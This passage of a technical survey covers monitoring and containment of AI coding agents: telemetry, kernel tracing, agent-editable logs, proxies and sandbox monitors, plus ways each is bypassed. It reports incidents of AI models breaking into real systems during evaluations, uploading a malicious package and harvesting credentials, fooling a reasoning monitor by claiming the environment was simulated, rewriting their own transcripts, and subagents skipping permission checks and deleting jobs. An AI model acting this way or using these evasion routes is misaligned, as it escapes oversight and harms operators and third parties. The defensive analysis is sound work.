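The coding agent's script could, for example, put a message in a folder whose contents are all sent by a mail program. In a test, Khan closed all three channels with a filter on system calls, but the filter blocks every file write, and a coding agent has to write files. A second kernel feature, Landlock, can limit writes to one directory, but the operator then has to make sure that no other program acts on the files there. Neither method protects against a tool that gains higher privileges or exploits a flaw in the kernel.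 Khan did not build equivalents for other operating systems.

The guarantee also depends on what the wrapper submits as a single effect. If it submits the whole command that starts the reporting script, one approval covers every file the script changes, and cancelling the run afterwards does not undo or interrupt those changes. For actions with several visible stages, Khan proposes submitting each stage separately. A developer can do this for a payment tool with two known stages, but not for a shell command, which can start any program.

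## Logs and tracing that report actions without blocking them

SoundGate can stop only the effects that are held until it releases them. For other effects, an operator has to rely on telemetry from the harness, the kernel or the services the agent uses.

Suppose the coding agent's reporting script has again read the secrets file and emailed the team. The harness logged the command that started the script, and the mail server logged the message. Only a kernel log could show both the read and the connection to the mail server, but it would not show why the script ran, and encryption would hide what the script sent.

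### Records from the harness

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic record, the span, covers one operation. Spans can nest, so the span for a tool call can sit inside the span for the agent run that led to it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers requests to the model. If every vendor followed these conventions, an operator could search the records of several harnesses with one query.

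The conventions are still changing, and in May 2026 they had only "Development" status, according to Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 required each tool span's name to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change the version it uses by default. A company may therefore collect records in both the old and new formats, and a query that uses only the new field name will miss the old records without any warning.

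Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a log the software company built of what coding agents do on its employees' computers. A script of about 280 lines runs at Cursor's hooks, including those that can block an action, but it approves every action and only keeps a record. In the first two months, it logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Elastic can now use one query to find which machines ran an agent that read a key file last week. The company also used the log to correct some of its assumptions. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and they used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users.

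To protect privacy, Elastic's script doesn't record prompts, model responses or file contents, so an investigator can see what an agent did but not why. Like any hook, it would also miss the coding agent's script reading the secrets file.

### Tracing in the kernel

AgentSight, the tracing system that Zheng and colleagues built, fills this gap with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. It records the agent's exchanges with its model in one stream and kernel events, such as programs starting, files opening and network connections, in another. The exchanges are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. It keeps only the events that come from the agent's process or its descendants.

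It then uses three clues to connect a model's response to the system calls it caused:

- **Process tree:** the system call comes from the agent or from a process that the agent started, directly or indirectly.
- **Time:** the system call follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

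For the coding agent, the model's response would contain the name of the reporting script, and a process with that name would start a moment later. If the script contacts the mail server five minutes after that, the contact falls outside the time window, but the process tree still connects the script to the agent. A second language model checks the combined trace for actions that don't fit the task.

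Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, ranging from 0.4% for compiling a repository to 4.9% for writing code. With so few runs, chance may explain part of these differences, but the slowdown is clearly small.

The AgentSight paper also describes three case studies. In the first, an agent building a software project followed the project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. But AgentSight does not hold actions for review, so the trace the model judged already included the transfer. In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments.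 In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by locking shared files. A late warning is much more useful in these two cases, because stopping a loop after a minute still prevents most of the waste.

The process tree and the time window both miss the scheduled job from the first section, because the system's scheduler starts it an hour after the agent exits. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, handles such cases by labelling what the agent touches. When the agent sends a new prompt to its model, AgentLoupe assigns a number to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the number, as do files that a numbered process writes and any process that later opens or runs those files. Network connections can also carry it. When the scheduler runs the agent's script, the connection that the script opens therefore has the original prompt's number.

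Bao and colleagues used 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model to trace this case from start to finish. In a second case, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file, and an agent in a later session loaded the file and followed the instruction. The labels linked the two sessions, which AgentSight could not do.

AgentLoupe slowed three similar tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%. On the same machine, AgentSight slowed them by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Most of AgentLoupe's extra slowdown comes from passing on the labels.

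Labels can also eventually spread to much of the machine if each process that opens a labelled file passes the label to everything it writes. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. The case studies show that the method can work, but Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

A label identifies the prompt behind an action but not the data involved. For the coding agent, AgentLoupe could show which prompt led to the email, and the order of events would show that the script had opened the secrets file first. Together, these are enough to detect a policy violation, but not to tell whether the email contained a key.

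A kernel-level tracing tool records only the system calls its developers chose, and it can read the model traffic only if its probes are attached to the right encryption library. These limits weaken Zheng and colleagues' argument that kernel-level monitoring leaves no system action unobserved, because agents cannot avoid the kernel. The records can also be incomplete. AgentLoupe, for example, cuts off very long messages and marks where it has done so. A program with administrator rights could presumably remove the probes.

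### Logs kept by services

Mail servers, code-hosting sites and model providers keep their own logs. The agent normally cannot edit them, and they record effects directly, whichever tool or script caused them. The mail server would log the coding agent's message even if the script had avoided every hook, but it has no record of what happened on the agent's computer, including the reading of the secrets file. If the agent and its user send mail from the same account, the server's log may also not show which of them sent a message.

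A model provider receives much more information, but it may not know which requests belong together. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on a February 2026 study by Anthropic, the company could not reliably group requests to its public API into agent sessions. It could see whole sessions only in its own product, Claude Code.

How long a service keeps its log also matters. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic had caught several attackers of this kind using stolen accounts or access keys.

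A service's operators may also have the evidence and not notice it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated computers. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

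### Logs that an agent can change

Coding agents usually keep a transcript of each session, which investigators would probably check after an incident. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI refused because a filter rejected the form of the command, not because the file was protected.

When resuming a session, all three products also passed a forged transcript entry to the model as a user message if it was in the right format. This happened in all eight runs for each product. An altered transcript can therefore mislead both the investigator and the agent in its next session. Li and colleagues did not study how often an agent would alter its transcript on its own initiative.

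A transcript is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes, since an agent that deletes the wrong directory by accident has no reason to hide it. A clean transcript is weak evidence that a deceptive agent did nothing wrong, because the agent may have removed the entry. Karger and Schell similarly erased the evidence of their changes to Multics.

Li and colleagues recommend keeping a log of every tool call outside the agent, where programs can add entries but not change or remove them. They also recommend that each entry identify the input that caused the action, such as a document or tool result. Elastic's log only partly meets the first recommendation, because the user who owns the log file can edit entries until a separate program copies them to a central server. An agent running with that user's rights could presumably edit them too.

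Even an unaltered log can mislead if it consists of the agent's own account. Anthropic later tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the intrusions. They missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as causing no real harm. A record of network connections would not contain this claim, although a monitor would still have to identify the addresses as real.

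### How fast detection and response must be

Telemetry can guarantee that the operator learns of each violation within a known time only if every relevant action produces a record, each record arrives within a known maximum delay, and the observer reviews all the records and recognises any violation. If the records also identify the cause of each action, the operator can trace the violation to a particular agent and prompt.

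The operator can avert the harm only if there is enough time left to act. Let *D* be the time from the action to its detection, *R* the time needed to respond, and *C* the time from the action to its commit point. The condition is

*D* + *R* < *C*.

Suppose the coding agent's mail tool sends a message one second after it starts. A monitor needs five seconds to receive and judge the record and one more to stop the tool, so it acts five seconds too late. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a directory from a storage service that can restore deleted files for 24 hours. A review of new records takes an hour, and an employee then needs up to four hours to respond and restore the files. Whether the files are restored in time depends on how often the reviews start.

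| Effect | Time to commit point | Longest detection time | Longest response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | 1 second | 5 seconds | 1 second | No |
| Deletion, hourly reviews | 24 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| Deletion, daily reviews | 24 hours | 25 hours | 4 hours | Not always |

With daily reviews, a deletion waits 12 hours on average for the next review, so the files are back after an average of 17 hours if nothing limits the restoring. Although this average meets the deadline, any deletion that waits more than 19 hours misses it. If deletions happen at random times, about 21% (5 in 24) miss the deadline. A guarantee must therefore be based on the longest possible delay, including nights and weekends if nobody responds then. The agent must also be unable to delete the stored copies.

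An operator can still prevent some of the harm from a sent message. If the coding agent has emailed an access key to the wrong person, the operator cannot withdraw the email but can prevent misuse of the key by replacing it before anyone uses it. This does not work for a customer's medical history, which the operator cannot replace.

PyPI's own security systems removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. This prevented further downloads but came too late for the 15 real systems that had already downloaded and run it. On one of them, which belonged to a security company, the package collected credentials, which the model used to get into more of the company's systems.

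Most agent actions probably leave more time to respond. In the Anthropic study that jc-aiwiki summarises, only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still 8,000 in every million, and telemetry cannot undo them.

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene or stop it. These requirements set no maximum time between an action and its review, so a company could comply and still learn of a deletion too late to reverse it. The coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

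### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

AI companies use many agents internally, including for safety research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic has also published details of its monitoring.

In April 2026, Anthropic described two monitors, both language models, that review records of internal use after the fact. The first reads only what the agent's model writes, including its reasoning. The second also reads the prompts. They cover different shares of the traffic from most internal users:

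| Traffic | Monitor | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common harnesses | First | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | First | 5% |
| Exchanges with tool calls that take actions, from the most common harnesses | Second | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Second | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Second | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reviews everything the first one flags. Anthropic says the second monitor covers most prompts from the most common harnesses, because most agent runs include many actions. A further stage removes about 95% of the second monitor's flags as likely false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then review about 50 agent runs a week by hand.

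A record can get lost at any of these stages. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the later stage passed on four of them. In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitors flagged both, but the later stage did not pass them on to researchers, probably because it focuses on more serious risks. An operator who wants to restore deleted work would need a different filter.

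Anthropic acknowledged that this monitoring missed some agent use and that there were simple ways to disable it. It considered the monitoring a significant defence only against "threats that we can recover from". This limit fits the timing condition, since manual review at this scale probably takes days.

The monitoring was weaker for evaluations, where the intrusions took place. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the three intrusions it first reported dates from April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July, during a review prompted by a similar incident at OpenAI. This delay of about three months was far too long for the affected organisations.

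Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. For evaluations, it also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier is not telemetry, because tool calls have to wait for it to check them.

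### Why detection also needs completeness

An observer cannot detect an action that left no record. In an example from the August report that rud.is summarises, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

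The damage in that case was obvious because the subagent deleted jobs. If it had copied data instead, there might have been nothing to notice. When telemetry has gaps, reviewers can use it to confirm the violations it recorded, but not to rule out others.

Anthropic's search for intrusions had this problem too. Its first review covered about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, but the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth intrusion in it, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is much stronger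 evidence than the first review, but it still depends on the scan recognising every sign of internet access.

Logging can also fail together with the control it backs up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the blocking of dangerous biological requests for about 50,000 contractors. The same setting stopped the system from recording which requests it would have flagged, so nobody noticed for eleven months. These were chats with people, not agent runs, but an agent's hook and log could easily share a setting in the same way. Anthropic still had transcripts of the chats, and a later review of them found no evidence of concerning misuse. An operator should therefore keep the raw records separate from the monitor's verdicts and ensure that no single setting turns off both the block and the log.

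Operators can find gaps in a log more easily if they look for missing records as well as suspicious ones. During Elastic's rollout, its deployment system showed that the hooks were installed everywhere, but no events arrived, because Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts and nobody had restarted it. Elastic now treats an active machine that sends no events as a warning sign. It also recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of the machines on which the agent is installed. These checks can reveal a machine that sends no events, but they can't reveal that one event is missing from a machine that otherwise reports normally.

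To ensure that the log includes every action that passes through the harness or the kernel, that component has to store each record before it lets the action proceed. The action doesn't wait for anyone's approval, but the agent has to stop whenever the log is unavailable. Elastic's script instead approves the action first and writes the record afterwards, so that a full disk or a bug cannot hold up a programmer, and the worst result is a missing line in the log.

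## Proxies between the agent and its tools

An inline proxy can refuse a request, which a log cannot do. Because it runs separately from the agent, the operator can keep the proxy's rules and records where the agent cannot change them. But agents produce several kinds of traffic, and the proxy handles only the traffic that goes through it.

### What each kind of proxy can read and refuse

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a service that runs coding agents unattended, for jobs such as correcting documentation and writing tests. The service uses separate proxies for model requests, tool calls and general network traffic.

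A model gateway carries the agent's requests to its model. It can read the whole conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls and any new tool calls in the model's reply. It can refuse a request, hold back a reply or remove tools from the list the model receives. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, warns that removing a tool does not replace checking calls. A model won't plan to use a tool it doesn't know about, but an agent that contacts the tool's server directly can still use it. A script's actions also don't pass through the model gateway. If the coding agent's reporting script reads the secrets file and sends an email, the gateway receives at most what the script prints.

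Many tool calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A company that wants agents to use its mail system, for example, sets up an MCP server that publishes a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes. The harness passes the list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends the server the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and a message, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The server may be on another computer or may be a program that the harness starts on the agent's machine.

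In MCP's original design, the agent connects directly to each server, as *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) explains. An MCP gateway sits between them and can read the name, arguments and result of each call, refuse a call, or hide a tool. MCP does not ensure that a call is authorised, which is why *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) recommends additional controls in the harness. Calls to the harness's built-in tools, such as the shell, usually don't use MCP, so they don't reach the gateway.

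A network proxy carries connections from any program, including scripts. Most traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can usually detect only the destination and the amount of data. GitHub's network proxy blocks connections to any destination not on an allowlist.

| Proxy | What it can read | What it can refuse | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Prompts, tool results and the model's replies | A request, a reply or a tool's place on the list | What a script does while it runs |
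| MCP gateway | The name, arguments and result of each call | A call or a tool | Built-in tools, scripts and whatever the server does after it accepts a call |
| Network proxy | Destinations, and content that is not encrypted | A connection | Changes to local files, and calls to an MCP server that the harness starts on the same machine |

Even without a security policy, an MCP gateway can affect security by how it presents tools. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven gateways. Four gave the model a full list of tools, and three made it search for the tools it needed. In one set of tests, malicious instructions that came with a tool succeeded in 41% to 52% of attacks when the model had the full list, but in about 16% when it had to search. Malicious text in the data agents encountered worked about equally well in both cases, because these gateways control which tools the model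 sees but not what the tools return.

### What makes a proxy truly inline

An agent may use a proxy by default and still be able to avoid it. A proxy is truly inline only if three conditions hold:

- The agent has no direct network route.
- The proxy holds the credentials, and the agent does not.
- No local tool can produce the same effect.

SoundGate depends on the same conditions.

GitHub meets the first by putting the agent in a container whose only network exit is the proxy. Before starting the agent, the setup program drops its permission to change the network rules, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. Calls to the MCP gateway also go through the proxy, so the operator must add the gateway to the list of permitted destinations.

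An agent can leak data through a site the proxy permits, for example by posting it on a code-hosting site where the agent has an account. In GitHub's ordinary automation service, every program in a job can read the job's access keys, so a malicious web page could trick an agent with a shell into finding and uploading them. GitHub therefore stores the keys for MCP servers in the MCP gateway and the key for the model in the model gateway. An agent that gets around the proxy then has no key, and the service can refuse its requests. But some sites accept uploads from anyone, so the operator still has to block connections that bypass the proxy.

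The coding agent's secrets file violates the second condition. If a proxy could log in to the test service on the agent's behalf, the operator could remove the real keys from the file, so a message could no longer reveal them.

A proxy that holds credentials lets any program that can reach it use them. GitHub warns against relying on the model gateway to authenticate code that is already running in the agent's container. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that services behind an MCP server receive only the server's identity, not the agent's identity or reason for the call. The gateway may therefore be the last place where a check can depend on which agent made the request.

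The third condition covers effects the agent can cause without using the network, such as a message left in a folder for a mail program to send. A monitor at the edge of the agent's virtual machine might catch these. GitHub applies this condition to changes on its own site. The agent can read the site but only propose changes, which a special MCP server stores. After the agent exits, filters limit the kind and number of changes and remove any secrets. A separate job with write permission then makes the changes.

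### Checking the request that the proxy forwards

A proxy that meets all three conditions may still check something different from what it forwards. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three flaws of this kind in an open-source gateway. Its developers have fixed them all:

- When the gateway translated a tool call into an ordinary web request, the call's arguments could alter other parts of the request. The gateway now keeps each argument in its own field.
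- A security rule could receive only the beginning of a very large request, although the gateway forwarded all of it. A rule that needs the full text now fails if the text is too long.
- The gateway could apply one server's permissions to a connection that led to another server. It now checks that the two match.

With the second fix, the gateway still lets a request through if a rule that forbids something fails. The gateway's documentation therefore recommends rules that state what is allowed, since a request must satisfy such a rule to pass.

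The July 2026 version of MCP guards against a similar mismatch. According to the Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), each request names its tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. Servers must reject any request whose header and message don't match. Otherwise, a gateway that read only the header might approve one tool while the server ran another, much as Watson's attacks made the kernel carry out a request that the monitor had not checked.

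### One call through the Agentic Reference Monitor

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), an MCP proxy that considers where the data in a call came from. In one test, an agent reads an email from an untrusted source that asks for a transfer of $50,000. It uses a formatting tool to summarise the email and then tries to send the summary to the finance department. ARM handles the last call in these steps:

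1. It receives the call before the mail tool does. It adds the call to a graph of the session and links it to the summary, which already has a link to the original email.
2. It applies fixed limits. For example, it refuses arguments of more than 10,000 characters, protected file paths, text that looks like an access key and tools whose specifications have changed since their first use. This call passes.
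3. It traces the graph backwards, finds the untrusted email and refuses the call.
4. It records the refusal in the graph and in a log, and returns an error to the agent.

If the call had passed the third step, ARM would have applied length limits to fields that often carry leaked data, and then the operator's own rules. It would then have forwarded the call and recorded the result before giving it to the agent.

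ARM uses five levels of trust. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's messages and the operator's instructions. The trust of a call *c* is the lowest level of any data in its history:

T(*c*) = min τ(*d*), over all data *d* that led to *c*,

where τ(*d*) is the trust level of *d*. By default, ARM refuses a call if T(*c*) is below the level of trusted tool output. Passing text through a formatting tool therefore cannot make it more trusted. However, ARM has to know which data went into each call, and its algorithm takes this information as given. This is a difficult assumption for language models, which can use a document they have read without copying any of its words.

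The program has only about 910 lines of code, which helps with Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Chinaei acknowledges that complete mediation depends on the operator routing every tool call through ARM, which ARM's code cannot guarantee.

### How a refusal can leak information

Chinaei's main finding is that refusing a request can reveal information. If an agent requests a protected file and receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found", it can infer that the file exists and mention this in an email. A monitor that only tracks data would not flag the email, because the proxy never returned any of the file's contents. Each answer reveals little, but an agent that requests many files can learn what the system protects.

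ARM responds by linking each refusal to the agent's next call and refusing that call as well. This can block harmless calls, and it can miss an agent that does something else before sending what it has learned. Read literally, the algorithm would also make the second refusal trigger a third, and so on. One refusal could then stop the agent's work altogether, unless the program makes an exception that the algorithm does not show.

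A simpler remedy is to have the proxy decide from the request alone and return the same message whether or not the protected item exists. In Chinaei's test, ARM refused to open the file because its path was on a list. It did not check whether the file existed, so the refusal revealed a rule but not the file's existence. But a vaguer message gives an honest agent less help in finding a permitted alternative.

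ARM blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's tests: the leak through a refusal, the payment email and a message to an untrusted address in an otherwise trusted contact record. A simpler monitor, which only checked whether each value had appeared earlier in the session, allowed all three. But Chinaei designed each attack to demonstrate one of ARM's features, used no language model in the tests and did not measure how often ARM refuses harmless calls.

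### How *Governed MCP* counted its paths

Chinaei assumes that every call reaches the proxy, while *Governed MCP* tries to establish this by listing the paths from agents to the system. Agents run in a sandbox and can reach the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel provides, and the gateway sits in that kernel. The recount that led the author to withdraw the claim of 123 checked paths gave this result:

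| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 that only read descriptive information |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | None |
| System calls for ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 that only read descriptive information, 5 that reach no protected resource and 6 that do reach one |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 16 |

The author considers ten of the 16 unchecked paths harmless. Five return only descriptive information, such as which tools are available, and five reach no protected resource. The other six leave a gap because they let programs store or fetch data and send or receive messages. An agent in the sandbox cannot make these system calls directly, so the gap mainly concerns programs that run outside it. The author plans to add the missing checks.

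A test program inside the operating system makes the list by going through the available functions, tools and system calls and noting how the gateway checks each one. For each of the 20 tools, it submits a trial call, which the gateway evaluates without running the tool, and confirms that the gateway returns a verdict. It also submits a dangerous trial call and confirms that the gateway refuses it.

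This is much better evidence than a diagram of the intended design, but the list covers only the official entrances to the system, not flaws in the kernel or in the compiler that enforces the sandbox. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, more than 20 times as many as seL4, so it would be hard to prove that there are no other paths. The list also applies to only one version of the system, and the author had added four database functions since the first version of the paper.

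One entry on such a list can cover many effects. For example, a tool that runs shell commands counts as a single checked path, whatever the commands do. Whether a path needs a check also depends on the policy. Under the coding agent's policy, reading the secrets file changes what the agent may do later, so an operator could not exempt a path to that file just because the path is read-only.

For these reasons, an operator cannot judge from the share of paths with a check, 73% in this case, whether a policy will hold. One unchecked path that can send data matters more than a hundred unchecked paths that can neither read the secrets nor send anything. An operator should ask for the list of paths, with a reason for each exemption.

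### Whether a proxy can judge a call without knowing its purpose

Even if every call reaches the proxy, the proxy may lack the information to determine what a call is for. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. The proxy receives a valid call to a deletion tool, and nothing in the call's arguments shows that the user meant something narrower.

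A language model in the proxy does not always solve this problem. The model in *Governed MCP* approved a command that looked like harmless renaming but hid a whole website by renaming every file in its directory.

However, many policies depend on an agent's history rather than its purpose. A proxy can enforce the coding agent's policy by checking whether the agent has read the secrets file, without determining why it is sending a message. The proxy has to store this information itself, because the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions and made each request independent. It also has to identify which requests come from the same agent. A request includes the name of the client program, but the client supplies that name, so it is safer to identify the agent by something it cannot change, such as the container its requests come from.

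Tracking the history is harder when the facts are uncertain, for example when a classifier rates a file as probably containing personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a monitor for such cases. It records how likely each file is to be sensitive. Before each tool call, it calculates the probability that the call would violate the policy and blocks the call if this probability is too high.

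In one example, an agent has two files. The first has a 90% chance of being sensitive and the second a 20% chance. The agent runs the first file through a redaction tool, which has a 10% chance of failing, then combines the result with the second file and tries to send it to an outside company. If all these chances are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability

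0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the chances may not be independent. The redaction tool might fail only when the first file is sensitive, so that the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.1. And the second file might be sensitive only when the redaction succeeds. The two risks then never overlap, so they add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the operator blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence allows this one, but a monitor that uses the worst case blocks it.

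The difference can be much larger. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and an agent runs it twice, a monitor that assumes the runs are independent will estimate a 1% chance that both fail. But if the tool misses the same data both times, the chance is still 10%.

Calculating the worst case exactly means considering all 2ⁿ true-or-false combinations of *n* facts, which soon becomes too many. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it, as long as the initial probabilities are correct and an attacker cannot influence the classifier's errors.

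The researchers tested the monitor on two collections of recorded agent tasks, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every transfer whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. A monitor that first turned each probability into a yes or no blocked 70% to 97% of these transfers, depending on the collection and the limit. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out the more complex tasks, for which the exact calculation was too slow. The tests therefore show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but they don't measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

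The method also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. When an agent combines many files, the worst-case risk can approach 100%, and the monitor then blocks every transfer. The monitor also needs a rule for how each tool affects sensitive data. Such a rule is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but agents often write their own scripts, whose effects nobody can describe in advance. Once the coding agent's reporting script had run, the monitor would have to treat the secrets file as possibly read and block all mail.

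The call history does not help with the deletion example either, since the earlier calls may not show which records the user wanted to delete. *Towards an Agent Operating System* suggests classifying calls as reversible or irreversible and requiring extra authorisation for the irreversible ones. The proxy can apply this rule without knowing the purpose of a call, but whoever gives the authorisation still has to judge whether the call matches what the user wanted.

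### Delay and false refusals

The cost of checking depends mostly on whether the proxy uses a language model or a complex calculation.

| Monitor | Average or typical delay | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | Less than 1 millisecond | Not measured |
| *Governed MCP*, fixed rules only | 0.011 milliseconds | 9 of 64 harmless calls (calculated from its score) |
| *Governed MCP*, with a language model | About 358 milliseconds | 9 of 64 harmless calls |
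| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor | 221 and 303 milliseconds on the two collections of agent tasks | At most 1.7% of blocked transfers |

The last figure is a share of the blocked transfers, while the others are shares of the harmless ones, so it cannot be compared with them. The same monitor averaged 1.9 seconds on a set of more complex security problems that did not involve agents.

The language model in *Governed MCP* is slow but clearly useful. With it, the gateway caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls, compared with 10 with fixed rules alone. The gateway made the same number of false refusals either way, so the fixed rules probably caused most of them. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because the author chose and labelled all the test calls.

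How a gateway presents its tools can affect a task's total time more than its security checks do. In the GatewayBench tests by Zheng and colleagues, tasks with no irrelevant tools took an average of 20.8 seconds when GPT-5.4 received a full list of tools and 30.1 seconds when it had to search for them. With 1,500 irrelevant tools, tasks took 64.1 seconds with the full list and 38.7 seconds with search.

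A 358-millisecond delay is acceptable for one agent that makes a tool call every few seconds. But the gateway can check only about 2.8 calls per second, so calls from several busy agents would have to queue.

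## Checking and holding effects at the edge of a sandbox

Separate proxies for model requests, tool calls and network traffic still miss some effects, such as changes to local files. An operator can close most of these gaps by running the whole agent inside one virtual machine, including the harness, the shell and every script the agent writes. A monitor then checks only what crosses the machine's edge. A message from the coding agent's mail tool and one from its reporting script both appear there as requests to a mail server.

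### The three channels of Kairos

Kairos, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built on this principle, has three channels between the virtual machine and everything else:

- The file channel gives the agent its working directory, such as a repository.
- The network channel carries every request to an outside server.
- The control channel is the terminal, through which the user's task arrives and the agent's answer returns.

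A firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy on the host computer. The virtual machine trusts the proxy's certificate, so the proxy can decrypt requests and read their contents, which most network proxies can't do. This setup requires no changes to the agent.

Kairos does not check what happens inside the machine, such as changes to temporary files, so it should have far fewer events to check than AgentBouncer, which checks system calls.

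If the secrets file is in the coding agent's working directory, the monitor observes every read and controls every message that leaves, so it can enforce "no send after a read" whatever the reporting script does. But if the file is on the virtual machine's own disk, where Kairos leaves the agent's credentials, the monitor does not detect the read.

### Release, refuse or defer

The operator writes a short policy that names trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive such data. For each outgoing effect, the monitor checks three things in order:

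1. Whether a rule forbids the effect. If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Whether the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source.
3. Whether the destination may receive the data.

The monitor releases the effect if it passes the second and third checks, and otherwise defers the decision. For example, it releases a request that sends only public data to an address given in the user's task, but defers the decision if the agent found the address in an email.

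The monitor cannot follow a value through a language model, so it compares text. It keeps a list of the values the agent has received from trusted sources and accepts a value only if it matches one on the list, ignoring capitalization and spaces. Nothing the agent writes can add to the list. To detect sensitive data, the monitor searches each request for any piece of text from a sensitive file.

A separate judge, which Hempel and colleagues call the oracle, decides whether to release deferred effects. It can be a person, but in their tests it was a language model. The oracle receives the user's task, the policy, the events so far and the origin of each value. It can release only effects the policy deferred, so it can't override a refusal. If the oracle fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

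### How the monitor holds an effect

Deferring is most useful if the agent can keep working in the meantime. Whether it can depends on the effect:

| Effect | What the monitor does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Stages the change in a separate copy | The directory as if the change had gone through |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a message | Stalls the request at the proxy | A stand-in reply |
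| A request that fetches something | Gets a decision before sending the request | Nothing until the decision |

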